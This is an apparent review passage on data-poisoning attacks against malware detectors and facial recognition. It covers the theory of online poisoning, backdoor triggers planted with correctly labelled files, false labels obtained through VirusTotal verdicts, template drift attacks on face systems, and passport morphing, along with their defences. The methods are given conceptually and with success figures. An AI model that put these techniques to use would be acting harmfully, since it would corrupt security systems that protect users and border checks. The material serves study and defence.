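To avoid all false alarms, the learner can flag only items that contain every remaining candidate pattern. The attacker sends malicious items that each leave out one decoy, and the learner misses them all until it has eliminated 5 × 1,023 decoys. A learner that must never miss malware is in a worse position because each harmless item shows only that at least one real pattern is absent, not which one.

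This matters for malware detection because commercial antivirus products are under heavy pressure to avoid false alarms. The figure of 5,115 doesn't apply to them directly, because they are allowed some false alarms. But the result suggests that the more strictly a product avoids false alarms, the more chances a malware developer has to get variants through.

Venkataraman and colleagues make some assumptions that favor the learner. It receives the correct label after every item and can update immediately, and the real signature never changes. The number of mistakes is finite only under these assumptions. If the attacker can change the signature or corrupt the labels, the learner may never settle on the right answer.

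These results also assume a strong attacker, who knows which algorithm and features the learner uses and can find convincing decoys. Finding decoys is harder if the malware looks very different from normal traffic. Suppose that at most half of the real patterns ever appear together in normal traffic, and the learner only has to classify malware and ordinary traffic correctly. For learners that add up weighted features, the lower bound in the example then falls from 50 to 10.

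### Poisoning as a planning problem

Later work treats the attacker as steering the model, because each poisoned item changes the model and therefore what the next item should be. *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning* (Wang and Chaudhuri, 2018) studies a learner that adjusts its weights a little after each example to reduce its error. The attacker sees the whole data stream in advance and can alter a limited number of examples.

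When a model keeps learning, the order of its data matters because an early change affects every later version. Wang and Chaudhuri found that attacks designed around this order did more damage than attacks that ignored it or simply reversed some labels. They also found that it was easier to attack only the final model than every version along the way. This matters for a vendor that trains a model continually in its laboratory but sends customers only an occasional copy, because an attacker who knows the release date may be able to concentrate the poison just before it.

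Wang and Chaudhuri found that learners whose updates shrank quickly over time were the most vulnerable, whereas Kloft and Laskov found that shrinking updates made an attack much harder. The results differ because the poison arrives at different times. Kloft and Laskov's attacker starts after the detector has learned from *n* genuine points, when each new point already has little weight. Wang and Chaudhuri's attacker can alter the first examples in the stream, when the updates are largest, and the later, smaller updates can't easily undo the damage. Giving new data less weight therefore protects a model that starts out clean, but it can preserve poison that got in early.

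Wang and Chaudhuri recommend methods in which no version of the model depends heavily on a few examples, such as averaging the model's recent versions. They did not test whether this works.

Their attacker has an unrealistic advantage in knowing all the future data. Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019), in *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, removed it. Their attacker sees each item as it arrives, may alter it, and passes it to the learner. The aim is to keep the total cost low over time, where the cost of each step is:

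λ · (how far the model is from what the attacker wants) + (how much the attacker altered the item)

The number λ sets how heavily the attacker weighs the result against the effort. At each step, the attacker uses the data seen so far to guess what will arrive next, plans a series of changes, and makes only the first. The attacker then checks the model's new state and plans again. Engineers control industrial processes this way.

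In one test, the learner had to find the centres of two groups of numbers, at −1 and +1. The attacker wanted it to settle on −3 and +3 instead. Over 500 steps, the total cost was:

| Attacker | Total cost |
|---|---|
| Does nothing | 3,643 |
| Minimizes the cost of each step separately | 3,372 |
| Plans ahead | 1,265 |
| Knows all future data | 1,256 |

An attacker who planned ahead did almost as well as one who knew the future data. The planner made large changes to the data at first to move the model quickly, then needed only small ones to hold it in place. An attacker who considered one step at a time never made the large early changes. Zhang and colleagues saw the same pattern on ten real datasets.

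They also proved that the attacker's disadvantage from not knowing the source of the data shrinks as the attacker observes more of it. In the case they analysed most fully, quadrupling the observations halves the upper limit on that disadvantage. An operator therefore shouldn't rely on an attacker's ignorance of future traffic, especially if the attacker can watch the same traffic for months. But the attacker they studied can alter every item and knows the model's state at every step, which is far more access than someone who uploads files to a scanning service has.

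### Where the theory stops applying

The largest gap in these results is deep neural networks. In Kloft and Laskov's model, each point moves one centre by a known amount. A training example for a neural network changes many weights at once, and how it affects another file's score depends on everything else the network has learned. Wang and Chaudhuri left neural networks to future work, and Zhang and colleagues tested only two simple kinds of learner. None of their formulas gives the number of files needed to corrupt a commercial malware detector, although researchers working on certified defences try to prove limits on the effect of hostile data for particular training methods.

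Face templates are closer to the theory because the network stays fixed while the template changes, but the result still depends on how the system compares faces. If it accepts any face within one radius of the nearest stored picture, the number of pictures already stored gives no protection. An attacker whose face is three radii away could add one picture at a distance of one radius and another at two, and the system would then accept the attacker's own face. The owner could still log in because the original pictures would still be stored, and so might not notice the attack. Moving a fixed-weight average of ten pictures by two radii would take 20 submissions instead of two.

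The theory also assumes that the attacker knows the threshold. An attacker who doesn't may have to stay well inside the boundary to avoid rejection. If every attack point lies only half a radius from the centre, moving a fixed-weight detector two radii takes 4,000 points instead of 2,000. For the detector that keeps everything, the number of points rises from about 6,400 to about 53,600. Keeping the threshold secret therefore adds more protection when old data keeps its influence for longer. But an attacker who can submit items and see the verdicts can gradually work out where the boundary is.

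Real attackers also have to build a working file, a valid web request or a face that a camera can photograph, and the best attack point in the mathematical space may not correspond to any of these. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* points out this problem in Kloft and Laskov's method for nonlinear detectors. In their web tests, Kloft and Laskov avoided the problem by joining pieces of ordinary requests and hiding them in a part of the message that servers normally ignore. The resulting requests were long and conspicuous, and the attack moved the centre at about half the predicted speed for a fixed-weight detector.

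A limit on where attackers can place their data may matter more than a limit on how much they send. *Distributionally-Constrained Adversaries in Online Learning* (2025) examines what a learner can still learn when an adversary must draw data from a restricted set of distributions. That depends on how much of the data can fall where the candidate models disagree. A million copies of a familiar harmless program might barely affect a malware detector, while a few hundred unusual files near its decision boundary could affect it a great deal.

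Checking labels stops an attacker from passing off malware as harmless training data. But it would not necessarily stop the attack on Kloft and Laskov's detector, because the poisoned requests were made of ordinary material and an analyst could correctly label them harmless. Venkataraman and colleagues' bounds hold even when every label is correct.

A system that labels its own training data can learn from its own mistakes. *Learning in an Echo Chamber* (2025) analyses a learner that sometimes receives its earlier answers back as if they were true labels, much as an antivirus vendor can receive its own mistakes back through VirusTotal. For some tasks, a learner that always gets true labels makes only a small, fixed number of mistakes before finding the right answer, while one that sometimes gets its own answers back can make arbitrarily many.

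## Poisoning a malware detector: experiments and recorded cases

Vendors have no formula for calculating how many hostile files would corrupt a neural network or decision trees, so researchers have measured this in the laboratory. In their tests, attackers who supplied between 0.015% and 9% of the training files made detectors let chosen malware through or block chosen software, usually with little change in overall accuracy. Outside the laboratory, people have sent misleading samples to antivirus companies and false reports to Gmail's spam filter. None of the best-known cases involved a backdoor in a commercial malware detector.

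### Early attacks on programs that write signatures

In 2006 James Newsome, Brad Karp and Dawn Song showed in *Paragraph* how to mislead software that writes signatures for computer worms. Such software compares copies of a worm and builds a signature from the pieces they share. The attacker adds irrelevant pieces, or red herrings, to every early copy. If the signature then requires two real pieces and three red herrings, the attacker can get the next copy past it by leaving out one red herring. When the software learns a new signature, the attacker leaves out another red herring.

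All these copies are worms, so their labels are correct. *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) credits this work as the first to suggest that an attacker can make a classifier fail without controlling the labels.

In the same year, Simon Chung and Aloysius Mok described an attack with the opposite aim. In their "allergy attack", the attacker sends hostile traffic that contains pieces of ordinary traffic to the software that writes signatures. The software turns those pieces into a signature, and the network starts to block its own legitimate users. In 2007 Chung and Mok argued that testing each new signature on a collection of normal traffic isn't enough to prevent this, because an attacker can choose material that the collection lacks, such as content that will only become common later. The check on harmless files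 that Saul and colleagues ran for Trident's rules has the same weakness.

### Malware labelled as harmless

The most direct way to poison a detector is to get malware into its training set with a "harmless" label. In *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, Košťál and Jureček (2026) used automatic tools to disguise real Windows malware, labelled the disguised files as harmless and added them to a classifier's training data. When these files made up 0.5% of the data, they raised the evasion rate against the retrained classifier from 26.1% to 92.8%.

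That is a large effect, but the evasion rate measures only how much malware gets through, not overall accuracy. A classifier can miss nearly all malware of one kind and still do well on everything else. The result also depends on every injected file carrying a false label. The choice of model matters too. *Robustness of Selected Learning Models under Label-Flipping Attack* (2025) found that models varied widely when an attacker reversed labels, and that a simple neural network offered the best combination of accuracy and robustness.

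In *Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines*, Dolejš, Jureček and Lórencz (2026) simulated a vendor that keeps adding files from an incoming feed to its training set. Their attacker knew roughly which features the vendor used, but had only public data and a substitute model to practise on. The most lightly altered malware did the most damage. When it made up 2.85% of the data and was labelled harmless, the vendor's model caught 86.0% of malware instead of 94.7%. More heavily altered files made up 5% to 7% of the data but reduced detection only to about 93%. With correct labels, the poisoned files did no noticeable harm.

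The damage may have been easier to repair than the fall in detection suggests:

| | Before poisoning | After poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Malware caught | 94.7% | 86.0% |
| Harmless files flagged | 3.2% | 0.9% |
| Threshold | 0.60 | 0.79 |
| Chance that a random malicious file scores higher than a random harmless one | 99.22% | 99.18% |

The last row shows that the poisoned model still separated malware from harmless files almost as well as before. The main change was in the threshold. A likely reason is that the vendor sets the threshold to keep false alarms low, and malware mislabelled as harmless looks like a false alarm when it gets a high score. The vendor then raises the threshold to remove these apparent false alarms and misses real malware. Choosing the threshold using files with trustworthy labels might recover much of the lost detection.

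### A filter in front of the training set

Dolejš and colleagues also tested a way to keep poisoned files out of the training data. They trained three models on a separate set of files. One judged each new file by its byte statistics, another by its text and the libraries it uses, and the third by its structure. The vendor accepted a file only if all three agreed.

The filter stopped 95.6% of the most heavily altered malware. The structure model alone stopped 94.2%, the byte model 25.0%, and the content model 18.4%, so the last two added little against this attack. An attacker who found a way to change a file's contents without disturbing its structure would therefore face a much weaker filter.

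The filter also accepted only 84.5% of clean files. A vendor that received 100,000 clean files a day would have to discard 15,500 of them or send them to analysts. The rejected files would probably include a lot of unusual new software, which is the most useful training data for an ageing detector.

It's unclear how much the filter would have reduced the damage. The 95.6% figure applies to the heaviest alterations, but the lightest ones hurt the detector most. Dolejš and colleagues describe the lighter alterations as highly detectable too. However, they used a reduced set of 12,500 files and only one round of poisoning, while a real attacker could watch which files the vendor accepted and try again.

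### How an outsider can obtain a false label

Antivirus products usually supply the labels, so an outsider can't just label a file "harmless". In *Weaponizing Ground Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a way to make these products supply a false label. Many antivirus products still rely on signatures, while a learned detector weighs features of the whole file. A small change to a file can therefore reverse the antivirus verdict but leave the features the detector uses almost the same. The attacker only has to submit files and read the verdicts, and needs no knowledge of the detector.

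Yang and colleagues tested a poisoning attack on eight learned detectors, using labels from 13 antivirus products. They chose 30 malicious and 30 harmless programs as targets and made altered copies that all the antivirus products mislabelled. They then trained the detectors on the copies with those false labels. The copies for each target made up 0.06% of the training data, yet the detectors misjudged 92.08% of the original targets. Average F1 on clean files fell by at most 0.15 percentage points. The attack still succeeded 82.14% of the time against the best of six defences.

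The attack was less complete on VirusTotal itself. Harmless files with suspicious additions received enough malicious verdicts to pass the usual thresholds. Disguising malware greatly reduced the number of malicious verdicts it received, but Yang and colleagues call this only a "potential" risk.

The usual labelling rules explain much of the difference. Under the rule that Joyce and colleagues used for EMBER2024, five independent false alarms are enough to get a harmless file labelled malicious. Getting malware labelled harmless is much harder, because the attacker has to stop every product from detecting it.

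### Backdoors planted with correctly labelled files

A backdoor attack can avoid the labelling problem. The attacker adds an unusual combination of features (the trigger) to harmless programs, and the vendor correctly labels them harmless. A model trained on enough of these programs treats the trigger as a sign of harmless software, even when the attacker later adds it to malware.

Three studies show how the method developed. In *Being Single Has Benefits. Instance Poisoning to Deceive Malware Classifiers*, Shapira, Rosenberg and colleagues (2020) tried to protect one malicious file at a time. Severi and colleagues built the trigger from the features that most influenced the model. In *Jigsaw Puzzle*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2022) designed a trigger that works only for the attacker's own family of malware.

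| Study | Training data | Attacker's knowledge | Share poisoned | Triggered malware that got through | Effect on normal performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapira and colleagues | 600,000 Windows files | Features, but not the model | 7.5% for a neural network, 8.7% for decision trees | All | Accuracy down by less than one percentage point |
| Severi and colleagues, strongest attacker | 600,000 Windows files | Features, model and training data | 1% | Over 97%, for decision trees | Accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points on average |
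| *Jigsaw Puzzle*, main test | About 100,000 Android apps | Features, type of model and training data | 0.1% | 74% to 98%, depending on the family | F1 of 92.3 to 92.8, against 92.6 without poisoning |

The 97% result applies only if the attacker can give a file whatever features the trigger needs. But of the 2,351 features, Severi and colleagues found only 17 that they could change independently in a Windows program without breaking it. When they restricted the attacker to those 17, between 17% and 44% of triggered malware got past the decision trees, again with 1% of the data poisoned. For a still weaker attacker, who didn't have the model and knew only a fifth of the training data, the detection rate fell by about 11 percentage points. Only 61% to 66% of the successfully altered malware still behaved maliciously in a sandbox.

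The more damaging triggers were also easier to detect. Severi and colleagues looked for poisoned files with an anomaly detector, which searches for examples unlike the rest. When the attacker used the more damaging triggers, the detector removed all 6,000 poisoned files, along with about 11,000 harmless ones. When the trigger was chosen to resemble ordinary software, the detector removed only 204 of the 6,000, but just 17% of the malware got past the decision trees. A patient criminal might accept that rate, since a malware campaign can send out many variants and needs only some to get through.

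*Jigsaw Puzzle* reduces this conflict by mainly protecting malware from one developer. Such malware tends to share certain features, and the attack computes a trigger that, combined with those features, makes the model classify the malware as harmless. The same trigger does much less for most other malware. This selectivity leaves a smaller trace in the model, and a defence that searches for a universal trigger was ineffective against it. The strongest defence tested was a separate model trained on the behaviour of thousands of clean and backdoored detectors. Given a clean detector and one with an ordinary backdoor, it identified the backdoored one 96% of the time. With the selective backdoor, it did so only 52% to 55% of the time, hardly better than guessing.

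The selective attack also worked under more realistic conditions. When Yang, Chen and colleagues inserted the trigger as working code in real apps, between 79% and 93% of the protected malware evaded detection across the three families tested. When the attacker knew only a tenth of the training data, the attack's success rate was 95% and 75% for two of the families, but only 49% for the third. Their tests mixed apps from the whole period at random to keep changes in malware from affecting the results. A real attacker would have to plant the backdoor first and use it months later, after the vendor had added new files and retrained the model.

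### Getting past the drift detector too

Even if a backdoor gets malware past the classifier, an analyst may still catch it. Some systems have a drift detector, a second model that picks out new files unlike the training data for analysts to examine. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) tested attacks on both models together in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*. Their attacker knew a tenth of the original training files. The analysts could examine 500 of a month's 6,212 Windows files or 4,103 Android apps. To succeed, a malicious file had to fool the classifier and look less unusual than those 500.

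Adding more poison sometimes made the attack less successful. This happened in drift detectors that compress each file into a short list of numbers, from which they must be able to reconstruct the file. Harmless files get similar numbers, which places them close together. When many poisoned files arrive, there is too little space near the centre of the harmless group to keep them apart, so the retrained model moves files with the trigger further out. Malware with the trigger moves out too, which makes it look more unusual.

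The experiments also show that the effect of poisoning is easy to overestimate. In the Windows data, the strongest alteration fooled the classifier every time without poisoning, so poisoning could not raise the success rate. With the weakest alteration, the success rate was 77.7% without poisoning and 85.5% after the attacker had inserted 1,000 poisoned files, so most of the success came from the alteration itself. Backdoor experiments need this comparison with an unpoisoned model, because a trigger that causes a clean model to classify malware as harmless is a form of evasion.

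The study, a short workshop paper, assumed that every file added during retraining came from the attacker. That makes the drift detector's unexpected benefit more impressive, but the result is weak evidence of how much poison would get through in a normal month. The benefit also depends on the drift detector's design.

### Making a detector block legitimate software

Getting harmless software labelled as malware is the easier task for someone who wants to damage a competitor. In *Trust Under Siege*, Lan, Demetrio and colleagues (2025) did this by adding a tiny file to harmless Android apps, in a place where it did nothing. Antivirus products already recognised the file as malicious, and about 20 products on average then flagged each app. The detectors under attack did not analyse that part of an app, so they were trained on the features of an ordinary app with a "malicious" label.

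They tested the effect on a collection of 40,000 apps, half of them malicious. When 1% of the training apps carried such labels, the detectors' performance fell by 15% at settings that allow few false alarms. To make a detector block one particular app, the attacker added altered copies of that app to the training data. It was enough for these copies to make up 0.015% of the data, or about six in every 40,000 apps. The detector then blocked the genuine app and continued to work normally on others.

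So few copies can be enough because a detector is trained on few other apps that resemble a particular banking app. If most of the similar apps are labeled "malicious", the detector is likely to classify the real one as malicious too. Lan and colleagues point out that a government could use the same method to censor software while appearing to protect national security.

The victims they have in mind are developers who build a separate machine learning detector and treat the antivirus consensus as the truth. They don't claim that antivirus companies train their main products on VirusTotal's labels. A government buyer would therefore need to know where both the files and the labels used to train a product come from.

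### Kaspersky and the copied verdicts

In 2010, the antivirus company Kaspersky showed how a false verdict can spread. By its own account, it created 20 harmless files, marked ten of them as malicious in its product and submitted all 20 to VirusTotal. Within about ten days, up to 14 other companies' products were flagging the ten marked files.

This is good evidence that companies influenced one another's verdicts, since the files contained nothing malicious. Kaspersky acknowledged that some of the products might have flagged the files because of their own overly cautious rules. The test is weaker evidence about poisoning a trained model, because it doesn't show whether the other companies copied the verdicts by hand, through an automated list or by training on them. It also started with a false verdict from a respected company, which an ordinary attacker can't issue.

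In August 2015, Reuters reported that two unnamed former employees had accused Kaspersky of secretly trying for years to make competitors' products flag harmless files. They said that staff had inserted malicious-looking code into copies of important legitimate files and submitted the copies anonymously to VirusTotal, hoping that competitors would flag the originals. They named Microsoft, AVG and Avast among the targets. Kaspersky denied ever running such a campaign, called such conduct unethical and said that it had itself been a victim of similar attacks.

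There is fairly strong evidence that someone was trying to poison antivirus products with altered files. Dennis Batchelder, a Microsoft antivirus researcher, told Reuters that in 2013 Microsoft's product quarantined harmless printer software. His team found that someone had put malicious code into a copy of a legitimate file, and then found many other files altered in the same way. The evidence that Kaspersky was responsible is much weaker, because it rests on the accounts of two anonymous people and nothing in the files showed who had made them.

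The alleged method closely resembles the one that Lan and colleagues tested a decade later. In the 2013 incident, however, a product gave a wrong verdict on a file resembling one it had already judged malicious. Nobody has shown publicly that the altered files entered a training set and changed a model.

### VirusTotal and Gmail

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, keeps a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems called ATLAS, which includes a case from 2020. Researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one family of ransomware, malware that locks a victim's files and demands payment. Someone had submitted many variants to a malware-sharing platform within a short time. The samples had the same creation time, and their code was between 74% and 98% similar. The researchers concluded that someone had made them from a single original with a tool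 that automatically rewrites programs. Some variants did not run, but antivirus products still assigned them to the ransomware family.

The case is good evidence that one person can quickly fill a shared source with artificial samples and have them labelled as real malware. ATLAS calls it poisoning, but the submitter's purpose is unknown. A person testing the rewriting tool could have left the same traces as an attacker. The account also doesn't measure whether any detector became less accurate.

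The clearest evidence of deliberate attempts comes from Gmail. Elie Bursztein, who led Google's research on abuse, wrote in 2018 that some spammers reported huge numbers of spam messages as "not spam" to mislead the filter. He described at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. Google could see the false reports directly, and their purpose was obvious. But Bursztein did not report how much extra spam got through, and he worked for the company that ran the filter.

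Gmail is also an easier target in one respect, because its users supply labels directly. Someone who uploads a file to VirusTotal can influence its label only through the antivirus products. Among the studies from 2025 and 2026, *Weaponizing Ground Truth* comes closest to a live attack. The researchers submitted 60 altered files to VirusTotal but did not check whether the files entered a company's training set.

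### Are the laboratory rates realistic?

A sceptic can reasonably object that no attacker supplies 1% of a large vendor's training data. According to Severi and colleagues, vendors need tens to hundreds of millions of labelled files to train a good detector. They can mix outside files with a smaller, checked collection of their own, and they generally keep control of the training. Shapira and colleagues concede that a fully successful version of their attack would take a few million files. They suggest that an attacker could submit these through a large network of hijacked computers, or hide the trigger in a popular code library so that other developers spread it unknowingly, but either would be a major operation.

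The table applies the shares from the experiments to a training set of 50 million files.

| Aim of the attack | Share poisoned | Files needed out of 50 million |
|---|---|---|
| Block one chosen app (Lan and colleagues) | 0.015% | 7,500 |
| Reverse the verdict on one chosen program (*Weaponizing Ground Truth*) | 0.06% | 30,000 |
| Protect one malware family (*Jigsaw Puzzle*) | 0.1% | 50,000 |
| Protect any malware with the trigger (Severi and colleagues) | 1% | 500,000 |
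| Fully protect one malicious file (Shapira and colleagues) | 8.7% | 4,350,000 |

For the first three rows, the sceptic's objection is not very strong. VirusTotal receives over a million files a day, so an attacker who spread 30,000 files over a year would add about 82 a day, too few to stand out by volume. The attacker could need to submit more than that, because a vendor trains on only some of the files it receives and may discard most of the attacker's.

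It could also be lower. Severi and colleagues explain that a small group of poisoned files can move the model's decision boundary if few genuine files lie nearby. If a vendor adds 49 million unrelated files to its collection, the area around one unusual banking app may be just as empty as before, and the attacker might still need only a handful of copies. None of these experiments used a training set of tens of millions of files, so nobody outside the vendors knows which estimate is closer.

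Using several sources helps less than it seems to if they share files and verdicts, as antivirus companies do. Human checks protect well against false labels, because an analyst who finds that an app labeled malicious is harmless can correct the label. They are less useful against backdoors, because the analyst would correctly approve the harmless program that carries the trigger.

Removing near-identical files may hinder an attacker more than either of these. Dolejš and colleagues did this before they split their data, and a vendor that does the same could throw out many of the lightly altered copies used in the attacks that take the least effort. Attackers would then have to make their copies more varied, and each change makes it harder to keep the copies close to the target.

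## Poisoning a facial recognition system: templates, enrolment and training images

Hostile data can get into a facial recognition system through the template stored for each person, the photograph submitted at enrolment, or the images the supplier uses to train the network. Researchers have studied all three in the laboratory. The clearest cases outside the laboratory involve enrolment, where people have obtained genuine passports using a photograph that blends two faces.

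### Moving a template towards another face

If a system adds every matching picture to a person's template, an attacker can claim to be that person and show the camera a series of faces, each close enough to pass but slightly more like the attacker than the last. Eventually the attacker's undisguised face passes, and it keeps passing for as long as the template lasts.

Biggio and colleagues ran the first experiment of this kind in 2012, using 2,400 webcam pictures of 40 people and an older face recognition method that did not use a neural network. Each template was the average of ten pictures. They simulated every pairing of an attacker with a victim, 1,560 in all, and had the attacker submit fake faces that could be printed on paper. Before the attack, the system accepted about 1% of strangers. When each new picture had a fixed weight in the average, five fakes raised the attacker's chance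 of acceptance to between 10% and 20%, and ten raised it to nearly 50% for most victims. Victims would have noticed almost nothing after five fakes, but after ten the system rejected most of them much more often.

The system had a separate threshold for updates, set so strictly that no stranger in the tuning data passed it. This did more to block legitimate updates than malicious ones. Without an attack, most people's templates never changed, because their own new pictures weren't similar enough. The attacker knew the exact threshold and could make each fake just similar enough to pass.

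The experiment favoured the attacker in other ways too. No genuine pictures arrived during the attack to pull the average back, and the system already performed poorly, rejecting several owners more than half the time. *Poisoning attacks to compromise face templates* (Biggio, Didaci and colleagues, 2013) relaxed some of these conditions. The attack still worked when the system stored several templates per person or used other matching methods, and when the attacker knew less.

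An attacker may simply want to lock the owner out. Xue, He and colleagues (2020), in *LOPA*, poisoned the stored templates of a self-updating fingerprint system, and the average rate at which it accepted genuine users fell by 42.86%. An impersonator, however, needs to avoid a lockout, because an owner whose face is no longer recognised will enrol again, which removes the attacker's pictures.

### Template poisoning with modern networks

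Lovisotto and colleagues wanted to know whether the attack would still work against modern networks and with a less powerful attacker. Their attacker has one photograph of the victim, perhaps from social media, but has never seen the stored template and can't feed images directly into the system. The attacker has to stand in front of the camera and wears a different pair of coloured glasses at each step to change appearance.

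They tested three networks (FaceNet, VGG16 and ResNet-50) on photographs of 500 people. They used 100 of these people to set the thresholds, divided the other 400 into attackers and victims, and picked 1,000 pairs at random. Each template started with ten pictures, and the system added every picture it accepted without discarding any. They counted an attack as successful once the system accepted at least half of the photographs that showed the attacker without the glasses.

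In the white-box case, where the attacker knows the network and the update rule, the attack succeeded against more than 70% of victims within ten attempts. How quickly it succeeded depended heavily on how the system compared faces. The ranges in the table cover the three networks.

| How the system judges a new face | Success after 1 attempt | After 3 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the average picture | 1–4% | 9–20% | 77–97% |
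| The same, with recent pictures counting more | 6–12% | 55–86% | 95–100% |
| Distance to the nearest picture | 38–61% | 93–98% | 95–100% |
| The same, with recent pictures counting more | 86–98% | 97–100% | 97–100% |
| A boundary learned from the pictures | 6–9% | 35–54% | 81–94% |
| The same, with recent pictures counting more | 10–13% | 49–63% | 71–80% |

This fits the theory of shifting centres well. A system that compares faces with the nearest stored picture is compromised fastest, and an average is much easier to shift when recent pictures get more weight.

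The system went on accepting the owners at almost the same rate, because their original ten pictures stayed in the template. This also defeats one of the protections that Kloft and Laskov proposed, in which the operator watches for a rise in false alarms and restores an earlier version. The equivalent warning here would be a rise in rejections of the owner, and there was hardly any.

In the black-box case, the attacker designs the glasses using one network and then attacks a system that uses a different one. The success rate fell to around 15%, ranging from 5% to 30% depending on the networks and how the system compared faces. Most failures came at the start, because glasses designed for one network didn't produce a picture that the other would accept. The 15% figure may be somewhat high, because the simulated attacker used information from the system under attack to judge which pictures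 would pass, and a real outsider might not have that information.

### Why a real camera would be harder to fool

Lovisotto and colleagues tested the attack only on a computer, without anyone wearing the glasses in front of a phone. They drew the glasses onto existing photographs, covering about 9% of each image. They cite earlier research in which printed glasses fooled face recognition in the physical world, but concede that poisoning needs finer control, because each picture has to be accepted and also be roughly the right distance from the template. Changes in lighting or head angle could put a picture at the wrong distance.

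The threshold is a larger reason for doubt. Lovisotto and colleagues set theirs at the point where the system wrongly accepts strangers as often as it wrongly rejects owners, between 0.9% and 3.0% of the time. A system as strict as Apple's Face ID accepts a far smaller range of faces, so an attacker would probably need many more pictures and have to craft them much more precisely. Face ID also requires a passcode after five failed attempts, which would stop most black-box attackers early.

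Lovisotto and colleagues argue that poisoning gives an attacker lasting access without a disguise. This is useful to a colleague or relative who can reach the device often, but much less useful to a thief who needs to open it once. Their argument answers the objection that anyone who can fool the camera once has already got in and has no need to poison anything. They raise the same objection against earlier work that let the attacker submit any image.

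Recent work has tested cameras more than templates. *Ghost Attack* (2026) used consumer electronics to create a reflection between the camera and the face, which evaded face recognition, spoof detection and morph detection at the same time. The attack had a high success rate in physical tests against five open-source recognition models, but it is evasion, not poisoning. It shows that someone can control what a camera captures without touching it, but leaves open whether that control is precise enough to move a template step by step.

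### Detecting updates that all point the same way

Lovisotto and colleagues also built a detector for template poisoning. An owner's new pictures scatter around the average in different directions, as the light, the pose and the beard change. An attacker's pictures all have to lead towards the attacker's face. The detector therefore takes the direction from the average to each new picture and measures the angle between one direction and the next:

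similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (length of *a* × length of *b*)

Here *a* and *b* are the directions of two consecutive updates. Their similarity is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. In two dimensions, with the average at (0, 0), hostile pictures at (0.8, 0.1) and (0.9, 0) give a similarity of 0.99, while an owner's pictures at (0.5, 0.1) and (−0.2, 0.6) give −0.12. If the similarity is too high, the system removes the suspicious pictures.

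Attacks are hard to tell from genuine changes, which can also move an embedding in a consistent direction. Growing a beard, for example, moves everyone's embedding in a fairly similar way, and an earlier defence that limited how far a template could move would have rejected such pictures. Lovisotto and colleagues compared the attacks with more than 1.1 million genuine updates, grouped by age, pose, facial hair and glasses. They report the equal error rate, at which the detector misses the same share of hostile updates as it wrongly flags of genuine ones. It was about 7% for most kinds of change and reached about 14% for glasses. Sunglasses were the main problem, probably because the networks' training data contained few of them.

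The detector caught over 99% of attacks by the second attempt, when the system was still accepting less than 6% of the attacker's ordinary pictures. On a phone that stored one new picture a day, a detector with a 7% error rate would discard only about two genuine updates a month, and the owner could still log in.

The 99% applies to attackers who take a direct route to their goal. Lovisotto and colleagues did not test an attacker who knew about the detector and took an indirect one, or who waited for the owner's own pictures to arrive between every two hostile updates. Either tactic would slow the attack down, but it isn't clear by how much.

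### One passport photograph for two people

An attacker can achieve much the same result with a single picture if the system lets people supply their own photographs. A morph blends two faces into one photograph that resembles both. If two people's faces are 1.6 apart in a network's embedding space and the system accepts anything within 1, neither person can pass as the other. A morph halfway between them is 0.8 from each, so both people match it.

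If a passport office accepts the morph, it issues a genuine passport that two people can use. The morph is likely to fool border staff too, because the traveller looks like the picture. Ngan and Grother (2025) explain in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B*, NIST's guidance for agencies, that morphs work best when the two people are of the same sex and similar in age and race. Free software and phone apps can produce morphs, and anyone can retouch the result or print and scan it to hide the traces.

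Nobody knows how common morphing is, because agencies without a detector have no good way to count morphs and successful ones go undetected. Ngan and Grother note that the known cases came to light through ordinary border and immigration work. They cite reports of cases in Slovenia and of activists who got a photomontage into a passport in 2018. These cases show that the method works against real offices.

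Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection* summarises results for five leading developers that Mei Ngan of NIST presented in May 2026. Over seven years, their products had become much better at recognising people but hardly any better at resisting morphs. A likely reason is that a good algorithm has to match a face with a picture taken years earlier, in different light, and that same tolerance lets a morph through. In the example above, tightening the limit from 1 to 0.7 would stop both impostors, but it would also stop every honest traveller who differs from their own passport picture by more than 0.7. Ngan hopes that if developers learn to tell twins apart, the morphing problem may go away too.

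### How well software detects morphs

Morph detectors come in two kinds. A single-image detector has only the suspect photograph and looks for traces of blending, such as odd skin texture or smudges around the iris. A differential detector compares the suspect photograph with another that the agency knows to be genuine, such as one taken at a border gate. NIST gave these figures for the best software in August 2025:

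| Detector | Morphs caught |
|---|---|
| Single-image, trained on examples from the same morphing software | Up to 100%, with 1% of genuine photographs wrongly flagged |
| Single-image, unfamiliar morphing software | Can fall well below 40% |
| Differential | 72% to 90%, across different kinds of morphing software |

Like malware detectors facing a new family, single-image detectors are less reliable on morphs made with new software, which keeps appearing. NIST recently added two more morphing methods to its tests, both based on the diffusion models that generate AI images. A differential detector is more consistent because it compares identities instead of looking for the marks a particular program leaves. But it needs a second, trusted picture, which a passport office doesn't have when someone applies for the first time.

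In 2026, Ngan gave the example of a leading differential detector that catches about 72% of morphs and wrongly flags one genuine photograph in 100. If one passport photograph in 10,000 were a morph, then among a million travellers the detector would catch about 72 of the 100 morphs and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so roughly one alarm in 140 would be real. Ngan suggests running such software in the background for now and investigating the flagged cases afterwards, which makes sense when so few alarms are real. NIST's continuing evaluation, *FATE MORPH*, ranks detectors at a stricter setting of three false alarms in 1,000. That setting would cut the false alarms to about 3,000, but the same detector would miss more morphs.

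### What NIST advises agencies to do

Ngan and Grother mainly advise stopping people from submitting their own pictures. The safest option is to have trained staff take the photograph in person and send it straight to the agency. Where that means too much travel, they suggest vetted photographers at post offices or town halls. Photo booths that send the image directly to the agency are a less trustworthy option, since somebody could hold a tablet showing a morph up to the lens.

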